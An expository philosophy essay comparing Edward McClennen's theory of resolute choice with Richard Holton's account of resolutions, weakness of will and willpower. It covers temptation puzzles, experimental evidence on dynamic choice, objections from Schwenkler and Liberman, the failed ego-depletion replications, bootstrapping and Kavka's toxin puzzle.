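# Richard Holton's account of resolutions and Edward McClennen's resolute choice

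## The problem of temptation and McClennen's resolute choice

Resolute choice is a rule for making decisions spread over time. An agent who follows it adopts a plan and, under certain conditions, carries it out even when she would now prefer to do something else. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed the rule within decision theory, the formal study of rational choice. Another philosopher, Richard Holton, reached similar advice from the philosophy of action, by working out what a resolution is and how people keep one. Both were responding to the problem of temptation. People plan sensibly, want something else when the time comes to act, and regret it afterwards if they give in. They would apparently do better to keep to the plan, but that means acting against what they want, or judge best, at the time, and on a common view of rationality that is a mistake.

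Johanna Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, sets out the puzzle with a coffee break and a television series. The agent can watch nothing (O0), in which case she gets her work done but has a dull break. She can watch one episode (O1), have a pleasant break and still get her work done. Or she can watch two episodes (O2) and leave the work unfinished. Her preferences shift partway through:

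| Time | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| t1, as the break starts | O1, O0, O2 |
| t2, after the first episode | O2, O1, O0 |
| t3, after the break | O1, O0, O2 |

She learns nothing new between t1 and t2. If she had learned that the first episode mattered for her work, she would have an ordinary reason to revise her plan. But only her preferences have changed, and they will soon change back.

Her outcome depends on how she chooses. If she chooses myopically, she does what looks best now without predicting her later choices. At t1 she likes O1 best, so she starts the first episode and means to stop after it. At t2 she likes O2 best, so she watches another. She ends up with O2, which she ranked last at t1 and will rank last again at t3.

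Under sophisticated choice, she predicts what she will do later and picks the best option still available given that prediction. At t1 she foresees that after one episode she will watch a second, so O1 is out of reach and she must choose between O0 and O2. She prefers O0, so she leaves the television off. This is safe but odd, because at all three times she prefers one episode to none. Thoma compares it to a form of self-binding that requires a sacrifice. The agent gives up the first episode to protect herself from the second, which she would not need to do if she were able to stop after one.

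A resolute agent plans at t1 to watch one episode, watches it, and stops. She gets O1.

The decision tree contains only options and rankings, so it doesn't represent whatever a resolute agent carries from t1 to t2. Michael Bratman's account of intention suggests what this might be. Bratman treats intention as a state distinct from belief and desire, since one can want to watch an episode, or expect to, without having decided to. An intention settles what one will do, so one can plan other things around it, and once formed it resists reconsideration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes the accompanying norm as a general rational pressure to stick to a plan so long as there is no problem with the plan. Holton builds on this idea, while McClennen starts with gambles.

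### The problem behind the 1990 book

McClennen's main target in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) was a problem for agents who violate expected utility theory, rather than temptation. In the chapter *Connections* he describes resolute choice as "a pragmatically defensible solution to a very specific problem". Expected utility theory is the standard account on which a rational agent values a gamble by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding the products. An agent who violates it can make a plan, meet no surprises, and still find later that she no longer wants to follow it.

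Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, discusses McClennen's example, which uses numbers from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. An agent prefers a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 with probability 33/34 and otherwise nothing. She also prefers a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Each preference looks reasonable, but expected utility theory rules out holding both. A 34% chance of playing the gamble amounts to a 33% chance of $2,500, since 34/100 × 33/34 = 33/100. The second pair of options is therefore a 34% chance of each option in the first pair. Under the theory's independence axiom, adding the same chance of winning nothing to both options should not change which one she prefers.

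The choice can also be spread over time. If the agent goes down at the start, she gets a slightly improved long shot, which pays $2,401 with probability 34% and $1 otherwise. If she goes up, she has a 66% chance of getting nothing and a 34% chance of reaching a second choice, between $2,400 for sure and the gamble on $2,500. At the start, her best prospect is to go up and then take the gamble, and her second best is the improved long shot.

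A myopic agent goes up, intending to gamble at the second choice. If she reaches it, she takes the sure $2,400 instead, because it then looks better. So by going up she really had a 34% chance of $2,400, which is exactly a dollar worse in every case than going down. A sophisticated agent foresees this and goes down. A resolute agent goes up and, if she gets the chance, gambles as planned.

Examples like this were ammunition in a dispute about expected utility theory itself. The economist Peter Hammond had argued that an agent who violates the theory's axioms will be inconsistent over time, and that rational preferences must therefore obey them. McClennen took Hammond's argument apart into several conditions on choice over time and showed that the axioms follow from the conditions jointly. Anyone who violates independence must then drop at least one condition. Lotito matches the rules of choice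 to the condition that each drops:

| Condition | Requirement | Rule that drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic consistency | Later choices match the plan adopted at the start | Myopic |
| Normal-form/extensive-form coincidence | A plan is as acceptable step by step as it would be if one choice at the outset carried out all of it | Sophisticated |
| Separability | At any later point, the agent chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were a new problem | Resolute |

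Separability requires an agent to ignore earlier plans and what might have happened but did not. At the second choice, she should compare $2,400 with the gamble as if someone had just offered them to her. This sounds like common sense, and sophisticated choosers accept it, but McClennen's case depends on rejecting it. Dynamic consistency requires only that the plan and the later choice match, and does not settle which should be adjusted. A sophisticated agent adjusts her plan to fit the choice she expects to make, while a resolute agent adjusts her later choice to fit the plan, treating her first evaluation, in McClennen's phrase, as "dispositive of evaluation in the future".

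The argument for doing so is pragmatic, since an agent who insists on separability does worse by her own preferences. In the example above, a defender of separability can reply that the resolute agent does better by her initial preferences but prefers the sure $2,400 at the second choice, and that it is not obvious why the earlier preference should count for more. Jaffray (2013), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, constructs a case where this reply is not available. An urn holds 90 balls, 30 of them red and the other 60 black or yellow in an unknown mix. The agent dislikes betting at unknown odds. If she goes up, she sees the result of a coin toss and then bets on red or black after heads, or on red or yellow after tails. A winning bet pays 100, and a bet on black or yellow also pays a tiny bonus of 2ε, win or lose. If she goes down, she gets 100 if the coin lands heads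 and the ball drawn is black, or if it lands tails and the ball is yellow, plus a bonus of ε in any event. The coin makes her chance of getting the 100 exactly one in three.

The sophisticated agent foresees that once the coin has landed she will bet on red, because she knows its odds. That would forfeit the bonus, so she goes down. But going up, then betting on black after heads and yellow after tails, would pay her ε more however the coin lands and whichever ball is drawn. She incurs this loss because she cannot count on herself to follow through on that plan, and no shift of viewpoint explains it away.

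### Intrapersonal optimality

A change of taste is a harder case for McClennen than the gambling examples, in which the agent moves through the decision tree without revising her view of what the outcomes are worth. At t2 the television watcher wants a second episode more than she wants to stop, and McClennen needs a reason for her to stop anyway.

McClennen took up such cases in papers of 1997 and 1998, using a standard already in the book. There he writes that a single agent can achieve, as Jaffray quotes him, "a cooperative arrangement between his present self and his relevant future selves". The standard for a good arrangement is intrapersonal optimality. A plan meets it if, compared with the outcome of sophisticated choice, the agent is no worse off by the preferences she holds at any time and better off by the preferences she holds at some time. Economists call a change that benefits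 some people and harms none a Pareto improvement, and McClennen applies this idea to one person at different times.

In the television example, the baseline is O0. As Thoma points out, the plan to watch one episode beats it at t1, t2 and t3, because the agent ranks O1 above O0 each time. A plan to watch two episodes would suit her very well at t2, but it fails at t1, when she would rather watch nothing than watch two, and again at t3. So the test selects the plan to stop after one episode without giving special authority to her initial preferences.

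The test leaves out the comparison between O1 and O2 at t2, though it does not deny that the agent then prefers O2. McClennen thinks that an agent disposed to act on that preference would have foreseen this at t1 and never switched the television on. Compared with never switching it on, being resolute benefits even the tempted agent. Thoma argues, however, that this does not give her a reason to stop once the first episode is over.

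According to Adrian Piper's chapter *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, McClennen requires in his 1997 paper that a plan be defensible both when the agent makes it and when she has to act on it. The coordination that planning makes possible saves scarce resources, which the agent values at both times. Piper reports that McClennen also calls weakness of will a "sign of imperfect rationality" in that paper.

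Resolute choice is therefore conditional, though summaries often omit the condition. Lotito, for example, describes a resolute agent who adopts the plan that looks best at the outset and later follows it even when she would rather not. Her later preferences play no part. Jaffray calls this the "dictatorship of the initial Self" and treats it as only one of several forms of resolute choice. The others are compromises between what the agent wants now and what she will want later.

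In the television example the two readings agree, because the plan she likes best at t1 also passes McClennen's test. They disagree if the first episode ends on a cliffhanger, so that at t2 she would rather have watched nothing than stop there. Her ranking at t2 is then O2, O0, O1. She still likes O1 best at t1, so on the looser reading she should watch one episode and stop. But this plan fails McClennen's test. Sophisticated choice still leads to O0, which she now prefers to O1 at t2, so the plan leaves her worse off by her t2 preferences. On his test, she therefore has no case for being resolute and should leave the television off.

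Hammond's best-known example shows that the difference can matter. Someone considers trying an addictive drug. She would most like to use it while it is harmless and then stop, would next prefer never to start, and would least like to become an addict. Once she has started, she will prefer to go on. The structure looks like that of the coffee break, and writers on dynamic choice commonly say that a resolute agent would take the drug and stop in time. But Hammond's description does not include how the addict would compare stopping with never having started. If withdrawal is bad enough that she would rather never have begun, the plan fails McClennen's test. (There is also the question whether an addict can stop by resolving to, which no ranking of outcomes answers.)

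Piper, by contrast, finds the condition too restrictive. Piper argues that resolute choice is justified even when the agent gains nothing by it, and that it then looks less like a useful policy and more like a law of rationality in Kant's sense. McClennen resists separating the rule from its pragmatic basis, but he allows that an agent who made no resolution might treat as relevant what she would have resolved had she thought about it beforehand. He also accepts some surprising results, including that one should drink the poison in Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, where the reward is for intending to drink it.

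The test also does not determine which plan to choose when two plans improve on the sophisticated outcome. In a separate paper on dynamic choice, Lotito asks how the definition should be extended to choose between them. The problem does not arise in the television example because only O1 passes.

### What people do in experiments

Jaffray thinks the fundamental problem with resolute choice is whether it is psychologically feasible. If an agent's successive selves are players in a game, game theory predicts sophisticated choice when they do not cooperate. But these players share some interests and cannot hide their intentions from one another, which should make cooperation easier than between strangers.

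Hey and Lotito (2007), in *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, looked for the answer in the laboratory. They gave 50 students at the University of York three sets of four decision trees, each set including one built like McClennen's. In one of these, going down gave a 25% chance of £31 and otherwise £1. Going up gave a 25% chance of reaching a second choice, between £30 for sure and an 80% chance of £50. A student might prefer the sure £30 in a direct choice, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. She is then naive (Hey and Lotito's word for myopic in the sense used above) if she goes up and takes the £30, resolute if she goes up and gambles, and sophisticated if she goes down. The other trees offered similar gambles in different arrangements, which helped to establish each student's preferences.

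Single choices are poor evidence, since in earlier experiments people gave different answers to the same question roughly 25 to 35% of the time. So Hey and Lotito also recorded how much each student bid for the right to play each tree, in an auction where the highest bidder paid the second-highest bid. That gave 24 observations per student. They then fitted a model of preferences to each student's data three times, assuming in turn that the student was naive, resolute or sophisticated, and kept the type that fit best.

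Twenty-five students were classified as naive, 20 as resolute and 5 as sophisticated. The three types behave alike if they obey expected utility theory, so the results are more informative for the 28 students whose preferences clearly departed from it. Of these, 15 were naive, 12 resolute and 1 sophisticated. The number of resolute students surprised Hey and Lotito, who had expected resoluteness to be difficult. They suggest that the procedure may have helped, because students had to spend 15 minutes bidding and practising on each set of trees, and may have used the time to work out a plan and see that it was worth keeping.

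These are best guesses about each student, and some were close calls. They also concern resoluteness in the looser sense, since a student counted as resolute if she carried out the plan she liked best at the start. Nobody in the experiment was tempted as the television watcher is. Still, the results suggest that many people will follow a plan even when they would choose something else if they considered the options afresh, which separability forbids.

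Later experiments found different proportions of each type. Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task. Subjects in Rome divided €40 between two sides of a screen, a random draw selected one side, and they divided the money on that side again before a final draw. Over 27 such problems, most subjects were resolute and a significant minority were sophisticated, so the near-absence of sophisticated choosers in York may be partly due to that experiment's design. Caferra, Hey and colleagues, in *Dynamic inconsistency under ambiguity*, adapted the task so that subjects had to estimate the odds from a shifting pattern of coloured squares. A significant proportion were again consistent over time, either because they were resolute or sophisticated or because they followed expected utility theory. Myopic choice was slightly more common when no real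 money was at stake.

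## Holton on what a resolution is and how it withstands temptation

The television watcher who stops after one episode has to carry something from t1 to t2 that a decision tree does not show. Holton proposes that it is a resolution, which he treats as a special kind of intention.

### Resolutions and weakness of will

Holton accepts Bratman's view that intentions close off deliberation and let people coordinate their actions. In *How Is Strength of Will Possible?* (Holton, 2003) he adds that they can protect earlier reasoning from later temptation. For example, someone may judge in the morning that it would be best to work that evening, and want to do so, but know that by evening she will want something else more. Normally she would simply decide in the morning to work, and intend that decision to hold against the desires she expects. For Holton, an intention is a resolution when part of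 its function is to defeat contrary inclinations that the agent fears she might come to have. He had called such states "contrary inclination defeating intentions" in *Intention and Weakness of Will* (1999), but changed the name to "resolutions" because it is easier to say.

Holton's 2009 book, *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, adds a second part to the definition. A resolution now involves both an intention to do something and "a further intention not to let that intention be deflected" (quoted in Liberman 2016, *Reconsidering Resolutions*). A smoker who resolves to quit intends not to smoke and also intends not to be talked out of it. Holton says that a resolution involves both intentions "at the most intellectual level". Schwenkler (2024) quotes that qualification in *How Temptation Works*, but Liberman does not, which matters for an objection discussed below.

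Philosophers have usually identified weakness of will with akrasia, which is intentionally acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Holton separates them with the case of a man who accepts that all the arguments favour giving up meat but goes on eating it. The man is akratic. If he has repeatedly vowed to stop and each time given in to a rare steak, he is also weak-willed. But if he cheerfully admits the inconsistency and has never intended to stop, his behaviour is odd, even culpable, but Holton does not think we would call it weakness of will.

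Someone can also be weak-willed without being akratic. Temptation often changes what a person judges best, so when she breaks a resolution she may be doing what she then thinks she should. Ginet notes in a review of *Willing, Wanting, Waiting* that Holton argues that addicts, by contrast, often do not change their judgment, and so are both weak-willed and akratic.

But not everyone who breaks a resolution is weak-willed. Suppose someone resolves to go without water for two days, just to see what it feels like, and after a day is far thirstier than she had imagined. Holton says that if she persists, she is at fault for being stubborn. He therefore defines weakness of will as unreasonably revising a resolution in the face of the inclinations it was supposed to defeat, and strength of will as reasonably maintaining it against them. Someone who drops a resolution because she now thinks it rested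 on a false premise is not weak-willed, even if she is wrong about the premise, unless the temptation itself changed her mind.

Holton originally claimed that this was also what ordinary people mean by weakness of will. He gave up that claim after running experiments with Josh May, published in 2012. In one, 97 people at the University of California, Santa Barbara, each read one of four stories, in which the character acted against both a judgment and a resolution, only one of these, or neither. When a man called Newman ate doughnuts against both his judgment and his diet plan, 74% of those who read about him agreed that he showed weakness of will. May and Holton concluded that the ordinary concept has no neat definition. People are more likely to speak of weakness of will when someone acts against their judgment or breaks a resolution, but neither is sufficient alone, and it also matters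 whether people think the act morally bad. Holton's distinction between the two failings remains intact, but he can no longer appeal to common usage to reserve the name "weakness of will" for one of them.

### The smoker and three explanations of strength of will

Keeping a resolution is harder to explain than breaking one. Holton gives the example of a smoker who would rather give up soon than not give up. Whenever someone offers her a cigarette, though, she would rather smoke it than resist, because one cigarette does little harm and gives a lot of pleasure. She can hold both preferences indefinitely, since it always seems possible to smoke this one and still give up soon. If she always acts on her strongest desire, she will never stop, yet smokers with desires like hers sometimes do stop.

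Holton considers two ways of explaining this with beliefs and desires alone, an approach he calls Humean. The smoker might have a strong desire to stick to her resolutions. Once she has picked a day to stop, she cannot smoke on that day and still satisfy this desire, so even an arbitrary date matters. Or she might come to believe that she will give up for good if she resists this cigarette and never will if she does not. Her wish to give up then counts against smoking it.

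He doubts the details of both explanations. A desire for resoluteness strong enough to defeat temptation comes close to a fetish, and since many people give up only after several attempts, the smoker has little reason to think that it is now or never. His main objection is that both explanations treat resisting as the victory of a stronger desire over a weaker one, when it typically feels like a struggle that takes effort. Holton cites evidence that people who regulate their emotions or attention against their inclinations show signs of physical effort, such as a raised pulse and blood pressure. Choosing from a long and attractive menu can be a struggle too, but he thinks it feels different, and passing over a dish brings none of the shame of breaking a resolution. This is suggestive at best. A defender of the Humean view could reply that a struggle is just how a close contest between desires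 feels, and Holton concedes that subjective experience is "notoriously misleading".

The next explanation adds intentions, a separate kind of state that can move someone to act even after the desire behind it has gone. The smoker then does whatever her strongest desire or intention favours. Holton thinks this still leaves out the effort of resisting temptation. It also doesn't easily explain why people's ability to keep resolutions varies with things that are neither desires nor intentions. Reformed alcoholics are far more likely to relapse when they are depressed, anxious or tired, and such states seem to affect all of a person's resolutions, including those about exercise and daytime television. Holton finds it more economical to suppose that tiredness affects one thing on which all these resolutions depend than that it separately strengthens each temptation or weakens each resolution.

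Holton describes willpower as a faculty that the agent actively uses, and she can have enough of it without using it. Someone who has resolved not to drink wine with dinner may know that he could refuse it, but have a glass anyway because he does not much care about keeping a clear head. An agent therefore needs some motivation to use her willpower, but Holton denies that this means the strongest desire wins. He compares it to running a mile, where a runner's speed depends on how much she wants to run fast, but also on the state of her body. Similarly, if an agent's willpower is strong, a weak desire to be resolute may be enough to hold off a strong desire to smoke.

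### Refusing to reconsider

On Holton's account, the effort goes into refusing to reconsider the resolution. He distinguishes reconsidering from revising, which is changing one's intention. Someone who fully reconsiders may end up keeping her resolution, but in the meantime she has suspended it, and neither she nor anyone else can treat it as settled. He compares this to taking the bolts out of a sluice gate to feel the force of the water, which then can't be held back. The desire may overwhelm or corrupt her judgment, or move her to act before she has judged at all.

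A smoker who has resolved to quit needs what Holton calls rehearsal, in which she reminds herself of her resolution, and perhaps of her reasons for it, without suspending it. Not thinking about the resolution at all works for someone who has run at six every morning for so long that he is out of the house before giving it a thought, but by then he no longer needs willpower. The smoker reaches for cigarettes automatically, so she has to watch what she is doing, which requires thinking about smoking. Holton allows that there are many states between rehearsal and reconsideration, and that rehearsal often slides into reconsideration.

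To stop the slide she would need some control over her thoughts, but trying to suppress a thought usually makes it more persistent. Holton answers that she only has to avoid developing the thought. People told not to think of the number two find it almost impossible to obey, but most people can easily refrain from doing a long multiplication, which requires a series of steps in order. He suggests that revising a resolution is similar. The smoker may be unable to keep out the thought of a cigarette but still be able to avoid working through the case for having one. Holton says he knows of no studies of this.

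He does have evidence that it is risky to think about the merits. Rachel Karniol and Dale Miller, who studied how children come to give up waiting for a reward, found that thinking about the benefits of holding out tended to make people give in, because under temptation they judged those benefits less valuable. The effect appeared only when the rewards for waiting and for giving in were broadly comparable. When the reward for waiting was much larger, thinking about it seemed to strengthen resolve. So the finding supports Holton best where the choice is close. (In *Rational Resolve*, a paper of 2004, Holton, in the abstract given in his *Bibliography*, adds that for someone who does not reconsider, the change of judgment is merely potential.)

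The psychologist Walter Mischel told children that they could ring a bell at any time and get one cookie, or wait until an adult came in and get two. The ability to wait appeared at around four or five, and by six almost all children had it to some degree. Holton reports that children who could see the two cookies did far worse than those who could not, and those who could see the single cookie did equally badly, though Mischel had expected that reminding children of the reward would help. The successful children occasionally murmured that they were waiting for two cookies, but mostly distracted themselves by covering their eyes, singing or making up games, and one took a nap. Seeing the cookies did less harm when the experimenters encouraged the children to think of them as somehow unreal.

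Holton reads the murmuring as rehearsal and thinks that seeing the cookies made it harder to wait by prompting the children to reconsider. That fits, but seeing a cookie may also simply make a child want it more, which a Humean could accept. Holton himself points out that the reward for waiting was more of what the child would get by giving in, so thoughts about one are hard to tell apart from thoughts about the other. He also has to account for the child who napped, who succeeded without any effort at the time. Holton reserves "willpower" for the effortful refusal to reconsider, so this child needed some at the start and then very little.

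### Breaking a resolution without reopening it

A person can fail to do what she decided to do without ever reconsidering the decision. Schwenkler describes a philosopher who decides to finish a section of a paper before teaching at noon. He answers emails, gets coffee, reads a chapter of a relevant book and tidies his bibliography, and by noon he has only a paragraph and a footnote. He avoids writing because he does not want to write, but he never takes back his decision, and all morning he thinks of himself as carrying it out. Schwenkler calls this temptation to violation, as opposed to temptation to change one's mind. Refusing to reconsider does not protect the philosopher from it, because he never reconsiders in the first place, and Schwenkler argues that Holton overlooks this kind of temptation.

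A person can talk himself into doing less and less without giving up his resolution, because decisions usually leave open what would count as carrying them out. In Holton's example, a man called Homer resolves to go for a run every day. A lap of the living room would not count. But if an easy twenty-minute jog is sometimes enough, Schwenkler asks whether two or three times round the block, or ten short jogs in a row, would be enough too.

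A specific resolution such as "one episode and then stop" leaves much less room for interpretation than "not too much television". Schwenkler agrees that specific policies, such as no email before noon, are often wise. But no list can cover every way of wasting a morning, and someone who has banned email can still stare out of the window "formulating his thoughts". A policy strict enough to leave no such room may also make the work worse, since writers often benefit from a break. Schwenkler argues that a person still needs practical wisdom to recognise what she is actually doing.

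The objection seems right, and it affects Holton's definition of weakness of will as well as his advice. The philosopher has been irresolute by any ordinary standard, but he never revised his resolution, so on Holton's definition he was not weak-willed. Schwenkler acknowledges that part of Holton's account still applies, since temptation can corrupt someone's judgment about what her resolution requires, just as it can corrupt her judgment about whether to keep it.

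### Whether temptation reaches the second intention

Liberman raises a different problem, about cases where the agent is tempted to change her mind. On the 2009 definition, a resolution withstands temptation because it includes an intention not to be deflected. But whatever tempts the smoker to give up her first intention would seem to tempt her to give up the second one too. Reviewers of Holton's book had already raised similar objections. John Maier wrote that the higher-order intention is "just another intention", and Sarah Paul argued that a tempting action already raises the question of what to do, after which revision is nearly automatic.

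Liberman tries to show why the temptation must spread. The argument relies on a principle about reasons and means. If a rational agent thinks she has a reason to pursue some end, and sees only one rationally permissible way of achieving it, she will see an equally strong reason to take that way. Applied to the smoker, the steps are these:

1. Temptation makes it seem to her that there is a reason to smoke.
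2. She can rationally break a resolution only on purpose, so there seems to be a reason to intend to smoke.
3. She cannot consistently intend both to smoke and not to smoke, so there seems to be a reason to give up her intention not to.
4. The rational way to give up an intention is to reconsider it first, so there seems to be a reason to reconsider.
5. Reconsidering while still intending not to would be irrational, in the way that having a second glass of wine is when one intends not to. So there seems to be an equally strong reason to give up the intention not to reconsider, and hence to reconsider that intention as well.

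Holton needs something like the first four steps to explain why an ordinary intention is vulnerable, and Liberman thinks that accepting them commits Holton to the fifth. Adding a third intention to protect the second would only repeat the problem. Liberman does not think willpower helps in general either. If the temptation is too strong for the willpower the smoker can bring to her first intention, it will also be too strong for what she can bring to the second, because both serve the same goal and she has no reason to try harder for one than for the other. Liberman allows that people may still keep their resolutions in particular cases, but he thinks the second intention is not a reliable reason why they do.

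Holton could reply in two ways. He offers the pair of intentions only as a description of resolutions at their most intellectual, so he could fall back on the 2003 definition, which mentions a single intention and its function. He could also say that Liberman's argument shows where the smoker's reasoning leads if she follows it, while his own claim is that she can decline to follow it, much as one can decline to do a long multiplication. The second reply would also answer Paul, because having the thought of a cigarette is not yet deliberating about it. But then the smoker resists temptation mainly through her ability to decline, and Liberman is right to the extent that the second intention adds little.

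Liberman proposes that a resolution consists of an intention and a desire not to reconsider it. People can rationally act against their desires, as they do when they file their taxes, so the smoker need not give up this desire before she can rationally reconsider, and the fifth step fails. The proposal also explains why some resolutions are stronger than others, since desires come in degrees. But if she can rationally reconsider while wanting not to, the desire is no rational obstacle to reconsidering, and whether her resolution holds depends on how strong the desire is and what it can lead her to do. Liberman allows that the desire may work by prompting her to use willpower, so this account too may need some such ability.

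### Ego depletion and its replications

Much of Holton's case for a separate faculty of willpower comes from experiments on ego depletion, the idea that self-control draws on a limited resource. In a typical experiment, some participants do a task that requires self-control and others do an easier version, before everyone does an unrelated task. Holton reports that people who had made themselves eat radishes instead of chocolates gave up sooner on insoluble puzzles, and people who had suppressed their emotions during a film gave up sooner on squeezing a handgrip. Doing mathematical problems had no such effect. Depleted dieters ate more afterwards, while non-dieters did not. Holton asks why, if there were only desires and resolutions, keeping one resolution would weaken an unrelated one. He concludes that willpower works like a muscle, which tires with use and grows stronger with training.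 For example, people who had practised improving their posture showed less depletion later.

These results have not held up well. Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016), in *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, recall that their own analysis of the published studies had found a medium-sized effect, with the depleted group doing worse by 0.62 standard deviations. Another analysis found signs of bias from small studies and, after correcting for it, an effect close to zero. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then organised a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants, *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect* (2016), which found no effect distinguishable from zero.

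Defenders of ego depletion objected to the task, a computerised variant of an older exercise in which participants cross out the letter "e" in a printed text. Commenting on the replication, Dang (2016) pointed out that people in the original version first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to break it, a step the replication omitted. According to Discover's *The End of Ego Depletion Theory*, Roy Baumeister, who introduced the idea, and his colleague Kathleen Vohs said they had approved the method under pressure, did not regard it as a definitive test, and would run one of their own.

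Vohs later led a larger test, reported in Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, in which 36 laboratories tested 3,531 people using tasks proposed by experts in the field. In 20 laboratories, everyone began by crossing out every "e" on a page, to form a habit that the depleted group would then have to break. Researchers later measured how long participants persisted at unsolvable puzzles. In the other 16, participants wrote a story with or without difficult restrictions and then answered questions that required careful estimation. The depleted group did worse by only 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant, and the data were four times likelier if there was no effect than if there was one of about 0.30. These analyses left out 30% of the participants under rules fixed in advance. With everyone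 included, the difference was 0.08, which was statistically significant but tiny. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, deny that even this test settles the matter. Still, it is hard to see how Holton could now rely much on an effect that its own proponents could barely detect.

The claim that willpower runs out with use depends directly on ego depletion. The evidence that training strengthens willpower does too, because the posture study measured the benefit of training as a reduction in depletion. The claim that willpower is a separate faculty loses its main experimental support, but Holton can still point to the effort of resisting and to the way low mood or tiredness affects many resolutions at once. That claim was never very precise. Ginet doubts that it is clear what it means or what would count as evidence for it, and by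 2009 Holton was calling willpower "at least a skill and perhaps a self-standing faculty", which is a weaker claim because a skill need not run out with use.

Holton's definitions of resolution, weakness of will and strength of will do not depend on ego depletion, nor does the distinction between reconsidering a resolution and rehearsing it. He had warned in a footnote that the depletion experiments gave no evidence for his conjecture that willpower works by blocking reconsideration.

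## Where the two accounts agree and where they part

Holton discusses McClennen briefly and favorably in *How Is Strength of Will Possible?*. Near the end of the paper, he turns from how people keep resolutions to when it is reasonable to keep them. He says that a complete answer would be a big task, but that others have made great progress and he hopes to "incorporate much of what they say". He first cites McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*, then revisions that Bratman and the philosopher David Gauthier proposed to McClennen's view of when resoluteness is rational. In a later note, Holton observes that McClennen, like him, asks whether it is rational to reconsider a plan rather than whether it is rational to revise it.

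Holton's abstracts for "Rational Resolve" and his 2009 book do not mention McClennen, and the first presents Bratman's view as the alternative. A comparison of Holton and McClennen therefore has to rest mainly on their arguments and on the puzzles both discuss. It also has to allow for their different vocabularies, since McClennen writes about preferences and Holton mostly about judgments of what is best.

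### Bootstrapping and the smoker

Holton returns to his smoker to raise a problem for anyone who defends persistence. Suppose she is young and fit, so cigarettes will not kill her soon, but it is in her interest to give up in the near future. She would also start the day better if she smoked this morning's cigarette. She has no reason to forgo it if she has resolved to give up next week, but smoking it seems unreasonable if she has resolved to give up today. Only her resolution differs between the two cases, so it seems to create a reason by itself. Bratman calls this bootstrapping and considers it unacceptable, because people could then give themselves a reason to do something just by intending to do it.

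One response is to accept bootstrapping for resolutions alone. If the smoker breaks her resolution, she may weaken her willpower, and she will have less confidence that refusing one cigarette leads to quitting. Holton thinks these considerations are important but may not outweigh the appeal of a particular cigarette. The concern about weakening willpower also relies on the idea that willpower grows with exercise, which lost most of its support along with ego depletion.

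Holton's own solution distinguishes reconsidering a resolution from revising it. He holds that a resolution gives the smoker a reason not to reconsider when the desire prompting her is one the resolution was meant to defeat. Only very unusual circumstances override this reason, such as the terrible thirst of the person who gave up water out of curiosity. But if the smoker does reconsider, her resolution is then one consideration among many, and she may rationally decide to smoke.

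Holton illustrates this with a perverse god who punishes everyone who gets a long division right. People could train themselves to get the answers wrong, which would mean learning to be irrational, or they could avoid long division, which would be inconvenient but not irrational. Holton compares the first policy to always deciding to keep a resolution after reconsidering it, and the second to not reconsidering. McClennen would presumably reject the first comparison. A person who gets a division wrong has broken a rule of arithmetic, but an agent who reconsiders her plan and still keeps to it has broken only separability, which McClennen denies is a rule of rational choice.

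Some bootstrapping remains in this solution. The smoker still goes without this morning's cigarette only because she chose today rather than next week, and Holton says that willpower has "bootstrapping features". He claims that they are harmless so long as the habit of not reconsidering is beneficial in general. People with willpower tend to do better at achieving their long-term goals, and he thinks this kind of success is a good guide to what is reasonable in practice. He admits, though, that he has not explored whether the habit is beneficial in general.

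McClennen's account has a version of the same problem. If the smoker would otherwise never stop, a plan to stop today could pass his test of intrapersonal optimality, but so could a plan to stop next week. The test therefore doesn't settle whether she should smoke this morning, which depends on the plan she adopted.

### The toxin puzzle

The smoker has some reason to quit whether or not she has resolved to. In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, by contrast, the agent has a reason to form an intention but no reason to act on it. A billionaire offers her a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will be in her account by ten the next morning, and she can keep it whether or not she drinks.

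If she plans to form the intention tonight and change her mind after midnight, she does not intend to drink the toxin, as Kavka (1983) points out in *The Toxin Puzzle*. Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out the rest of Kavka's argument in steps. By tomorrow afternoon, drinking cannot affect whether she gets the money, so she will have no good reason to drink and a substantial reason not to. She knows this tonight, and she cannot intend to do something she believes to be irrational in this way. She therefore cannot form the intention, so she cannot win the money.

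McClennen and Gauthier are the most prominent dissenters, according to *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?*. McClennen's argument uses a slightly different version of the puzzle, which Bratman (1992) examines at length in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. In this version, the machine also tests whether the agent has the capacity to act on her plan, which requires that she not later reconsider and abandon her intention. A sophisticated agent foresees that she would refuse to drink, so she gets no money and stays well. A resolute agent forms the intention, collects the million dollars and drinks.

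The toxin case meets McClennen's condition that the later self should benefit as well as the earlier one. Even in the afternoon, when it is time to drink, the agent would rather be ill with a million dollars than well without it. She would most like to have the money and stay well, much as the television watcher at t2 would like a second episode. But someone disposed to act on that preference would have failed the machine's test. McClennen describes the case as a problem of coordination between the agent this evening and the agent tomorrow.

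Holton thinks that if the agent reconsiders once she has the money, the rational course is to change her mind and not drink. Whether she should reconsider is a harder question. Her intention has served its purpose, which is normally a good reason to reconsider, but it is also a resolution, meant to overcome the desire to avoid a day of illness. Holton thinks this conflict explains why people are so unsure what to say about the puzzle.

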